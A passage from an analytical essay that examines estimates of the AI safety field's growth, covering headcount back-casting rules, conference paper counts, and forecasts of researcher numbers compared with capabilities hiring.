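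| McAleese's non-technical FTEs | 86 (2022) | 489 (2025) | 78% |

McAleese also fitted a curve to his technical data for 2010–2025, and it gives only 21% a year.

### Why the conference figures are so high

Part of the growth in safety papers came from conferences accepting more papers overall. At the three conferences in the table, the number of accepted papers on all subjects grew by 36% a year between 2023 and 2025, while safety's share of them doubled each year. As a result, the number of safety papers grew about 2.7-fold a year. AI conferences were already growing before 2023. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, or 26% growth a year. That slightly overstates the trend, because one of the five did not meet in 2014.

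The growth rate also depends on how strictly the analyst defines a safety paper. *Whose Safety?* used a language model to pick out possible safety papers, then dropped those that treated safety only as a side note. The researchers found that the loose first step had not created the upward trend, since the share before the second step was about 1.5–2 percentage points higher in every year. But the looser definition gives much slower percentage growth. Adding 1.5 points to each year would turn a 13-fold rise, from 0.5% to 6.4%, into a fourfold one, from 2% to 7.9%. The number of papers would then have grown by about 63% a year instead of 107%.

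A broader definition of safety lowers the rate further. Suppose the ten conferences had also accepted 1,000 papers on robustness and explainability in 2020, and that the number of these papers grew only as fast as the conferences. Together with the 34 safety papers, the total would be 1,034 in 2020 and about 4,180 in 2025, or 32% growth a year. That is close to ETO's 33%, although the 1,000 is an invented figure.

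### Why McAleese's curve gives 21%

McAleese had no staff numbers for most past years, so he estimated them by back-casting, which means inferring a field's past size from present data. He used each organisation's current size and founding date. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* assumes steady growth from zero, while *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* assumes that each organisation had always been its current size.

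The example is a hypothetical organisation founded in 2010 that has 30 safety researchers in 2025. The last column shows an invented history in which it did most of its hiring recently.

| Year | Always its current size | Steady growth from zero | Invented true history |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2010 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 2015 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| 2020 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| 2025 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Annual growth, 2015–2025 | 0% | 12% | 22% |

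Under the 2025 rule, a field's total headcount rises only when someone founds an organisation. All later hiring is counted as if it had happened on the founding date, which overstates the field's past size and understates its growth. The rule has the opposite effect for organisations that have shrunk.

Applying both rules to every technical organisation in the 2025 table shows how much the choice of rule matters. Under the second rule, the calculation treats organisations that have closed as growing steadily until they closed.

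| Rule | FTEs in 2010 | FTEs in 2020 | FTEs in 2025 | Annual growth, 2010–2025 | Annual growth, 2020–2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always its current size | 50 | 154 | 604 | 18% | 31% |
| Steady growth from zero | 7 | 70 | 604 | 35% | 54% |

The first rule gives 18% over the whole period, rather than McAleese's 21%, because this calculation uses only the first and last years, while McAleese fitted a curve to all of them. Growth was faster after 2020 under either rule, so a single rate for 2010–2025 understates recent growth.

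Readers questioned the early figures. One who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then researching existential risk from AI, compared with about 50 in McAleese's data. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and gave the example of Google DeepMind, to which his model assigned 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. Without DeepMind, his table has 26 FTEs in 2015, so the reader's guess would be right if DeepMind had no more than about four.

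McAleese suggested it might be more realistic to assume each organisation starts with one person and grows steadily, but pointed out that this would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then level off.

The rule change also explains nearly all of the gap between his two estimates for 2016. That gap had led another reader to suspect a large undercount.

McAleese described the non-technical series as growing by about 30% a year, but also found that a straight line fitted it well. Linear growth means adding the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. For example, a field that adds 30 people a year grows by 60% when it has 50 people and by about 7% when it has 450.

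### Growth that exists only in the records

The latest total can rise without the field growing if analysts discover an organisation that has existed for years or improve the classifier they use to identify safety papers. If the old classifier found 70% of safety papers and the new one finds 85%, the count rises by 21% even with no new papers. Analysts can avoid this second problem by running the new classifier on every year.

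Leaving out closed organisations makes growth look faster, because the earlier total omits people who worked in the field. The 2025 technical table includes three organisations that closed in 2024, with a total of 25 FTEs. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also appears in the non-technical table as an advocacy group founded in 2024. MIRI's change of work therefore counts as one closure and one new organisation across the two tables.

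Data from an incomplete year can make growth look slower than it is. One reader thought the 2025 figures showed growth levelling off, but McAleese replied that it was only September, so some of that year's new organisations did not exist yet.

Growth rates measured over short periods are also unreliable. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the research group Concordia AI counted about 36 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. That is a growth rate of 74% a year, but the monthly counts are so small that, allowing for chance alone, the rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 185%. Conference deadlines could distort the counts further.

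The meaning of "AI safety" has also changed, especially since chatbots became widely used after 2022. *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (2020) found that interpretability and explainable AI, counted together, were the largest source of growth. *Whose Safety?* would put much of the explainability work in a separate class, and the growth it found came mainly from other areas, as these approximate numbers show.

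| Type of safety paper in *Whose Safety?* | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 | 417 |
| Attacking, defending, training and testing models | 6 | 770 |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 |

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason and decide, barely grew while the total rose 38-fold. Someone who thinks of safety mainly as this kind of theory would see a stagnant field. Much of the work in the areas that did grow concerns language models, and some of the people doing it may have worked on model training or computer security before anyone called that AI safety.

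Labels that researchers choose for themselves can change even faster. McAleese found 45 Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, an increase of at least 88% a year. Some of these people had probably studied technology policy for years before they added the tag.

### Following the same organisations

To separate real growth from better coverage, an analyst can follow a fixed set of organisations and treat the others according to when they were founded:

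1. Estimate the staff of every organisation on the earlier list at both dates, using the same rule and including any that have closed.
2. Add organisations founded between the two dates to the later total only.
3. When an older organisation turns up that the first list missed, estimate its size at the earlier date and add it to both totals.

McAleese's tables provide enough information for the first two steps.

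| FTEs | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---:|---:|
| Organisations named in the 2022 count, in 2022 | 197 | 76 |
| The same organisations in 2025 | 223 | 166 |
| Older organisations that appear only in the 2025 count | 143 | 128 |
| Organisations founded in 2023–2025 | 238 | 195 |
| Total in 2025 | 604 | 489 |

The 21 technical organisations grew from 197 FTEs to 223, or 4% a year. Leaving the four that had closed or dropped off the list out of the 2022 figure raises the growth rate to 10% a year. Apart Research grew from four FTEs to 30, while the other 20 organisations had a combined 193 in both years.

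That result is hard to believe, given how quickly the AI companies were hiring. A likely cause is McAleese's figure of 40 for Anthropic, which may be too low. If the true number was 120, the fixed set would have grown by 15% a year. A fixed set's growth rate is only as reliable as the staff estimates behind it. Here the set is most useful for showing that most of the published growth came from new organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR.

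The non-technical organisations grew much faster, at 30% a year. Some of that growth comes from the overcount at the Leverhulme Centre, where the estimate rose from four to 25 FTEs. If the centre is counted as about six FTEs instead, the rate falls to 25%.

For the third step, nobody knows how many staff the newly added older organisations had in 2022, but they must have had some. The possible staff numbers give a range for overall growth between 2022 and 2025, excluding unaffiliated people in both years.

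| Size of those older organisations in 2022 | Technical growth a year | Non-technical growth a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same as in 2025 | 21% | 34% |
| Half as large | 31% | 52% |
| No staff | 45% | 86% |

The middle row seems the most reasonable and puts recent technical growth at around 30% a year. The 21% in the first row matches McAleese's fitted curve only by coincidence, since the curve covers 15 years. These figures suggest that governance has grown faster than technical safety, though non-technical work is less clearly defined and its numbers are rougher. One reader thought governance was growing more slowly, even in the last three years.

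### The forecast of 1,000 researchers

McAleese's 2022 post gives two versions of its forecast for the number of technical researchers. He fitted a curve that grew by 28% a year and used it to predict an increase from about 200 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2028, which requires growth of 31% a year. In his conclusion, he predicted an increase from about 300 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2030, which requires only 16% a year.

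His 2025 count is an early test of the old curve, which predicted 484 technical FTEs for that year. He counted 604. The curve had started too low, at about 230 in 2022, when his own count for that year was 277. Starting from 277 and growing 28% a year, it would have reached 581 in 2025, within 4% of his count.

The two figures are based on different lists, however. Removing the 143 FTEs at older organisations that he had missed in 2022 would reduce the 604 to 461, slightly below the forecast. The old curve also included unaffiliated researchers, whom the 2025 count mostly leaves out. The forecast has been close so far, but the comparison is too imprecise to show whether growth was slightly faster or slower than he expected.

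If the technical field grew 21% a year from 604 in September 2025, it would reach 1,000 in the spring of 2028. At 30% a year, it would reach 1,000 in the autumn of 2027. Under a broader definition, it may have done so already. Replacing McAleese's company figures with Olson's March 2026 tally gives a total of about 890, and the reader who suspected a large undercount would have put the 2025 total at 900 to 1,200.

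McAleese's other predictions were too low. He expected the number of technical organisations to double from 20 to 40 by 2029, but listed 67 active ones in 2025. Twenty of those were older organisations missing from his first technical list, but the remaining 47 still exceed his forecast.

He also expected the number of papers and posts to grow at the same rate as the number of researchers, reasoning from Lotka's law that a larger field has proportionally more people at every level of output. But technical FTEs roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while safety papers at the three leading conferences rose more than 15-fold, from 48 to 744. Many of the new papers must have come from people outside his list or from researchers who had not previously submitted safety work to these conferences. Paper counts are therefore a poor basis for forecasting the number of researchers.

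### Is capabilities work growing faster?

A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compared its 21% growth rate with a chart from another source and concluded that the capabilities field was growing by about 30–40% a year. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* gives figures that would support a similar or higher rate. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, or roughly 80% a year, and the number of machine-learning papers has doubled about every two years, or 41% a year.

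These rates are not comparable with McAleese's 21%, because his rule ignores hiring at existing organisations, which is all the OpenAI figures measure. Applied to OpenAI, his rule would give 3,000 employees in every year since its founding and a growth rate of zero. The periods also differ, since his curve begins in 2010, when very few people worked on AI safety.

Company staff numbers also include people who do no research. OpenAI's plan to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026 covered sales and product development as well as research and engineering, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. If a company grows from 1,000 people to 2,000 while its researchers and engineers increase from 600 to 900, its total staff has grown by 100% but its technical staff by 50%. Epoch AI, which collects company staff figures, warns that comparisons between OpenAI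 and Google DeepMind are inexact, because OpenAI's total includes support staff while Google may employ similar people outside its AI division. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is hard to define the workforce that truly advances capabilities.

Even total staff numbers at AI companies are uncertain. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) uses market-research data to estimate annual staff growth of 100% at OpenAI, 140% at Anthropic and 40% at Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's figures, which come from company statements and media reports, give 70% for OpenAI and 200% for Anthropic. Some sources give only a month or year for each figure, and Heninger found that the choice of exact dates could change a growth rate by 40 percentage points, almost twice McAleese's 21% growth rate.

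The market-research figure for OpenAI in 2025 was about 7,400 employees. That now looks far too high, since Business Chief put the total at about 4,500 in 2026.

Papers allow a fairer comparison because the same people apply the same rules to safety papers and other papers. At the three leading conferences, the number of safety papers grew by 171% a year between 2023 and 2025, and the number of other papers by 33%. Under ETO's broader definition, safety stayed at about 2% of AI research, so it grew at about the same rate as the rest. Neither comparison supports the claim that safety is growing more slowly. Both are limited, however, because most non-safety papers do not advance the most capable models, and much of the research that advances those models stays inside companies.

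The claim may well be true inside the leading companies. McAleese's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic add up to 55 technical safety staff in 2022 and 85 in 2025. That is an increase of 16% a year, far below any estimate of the companies' overall growth. But his figures cover only dedicated teams and are probably too low. Comparing his 55 with Olson's figure of about 370 for the same companies in 2026 would give growth of more than 70% a year, but much of that would come from a wider definition of safety staff. For a reliable answer, each company would need to report its numbers of safety and capabilities researchers under the same definitions for several years in a row.
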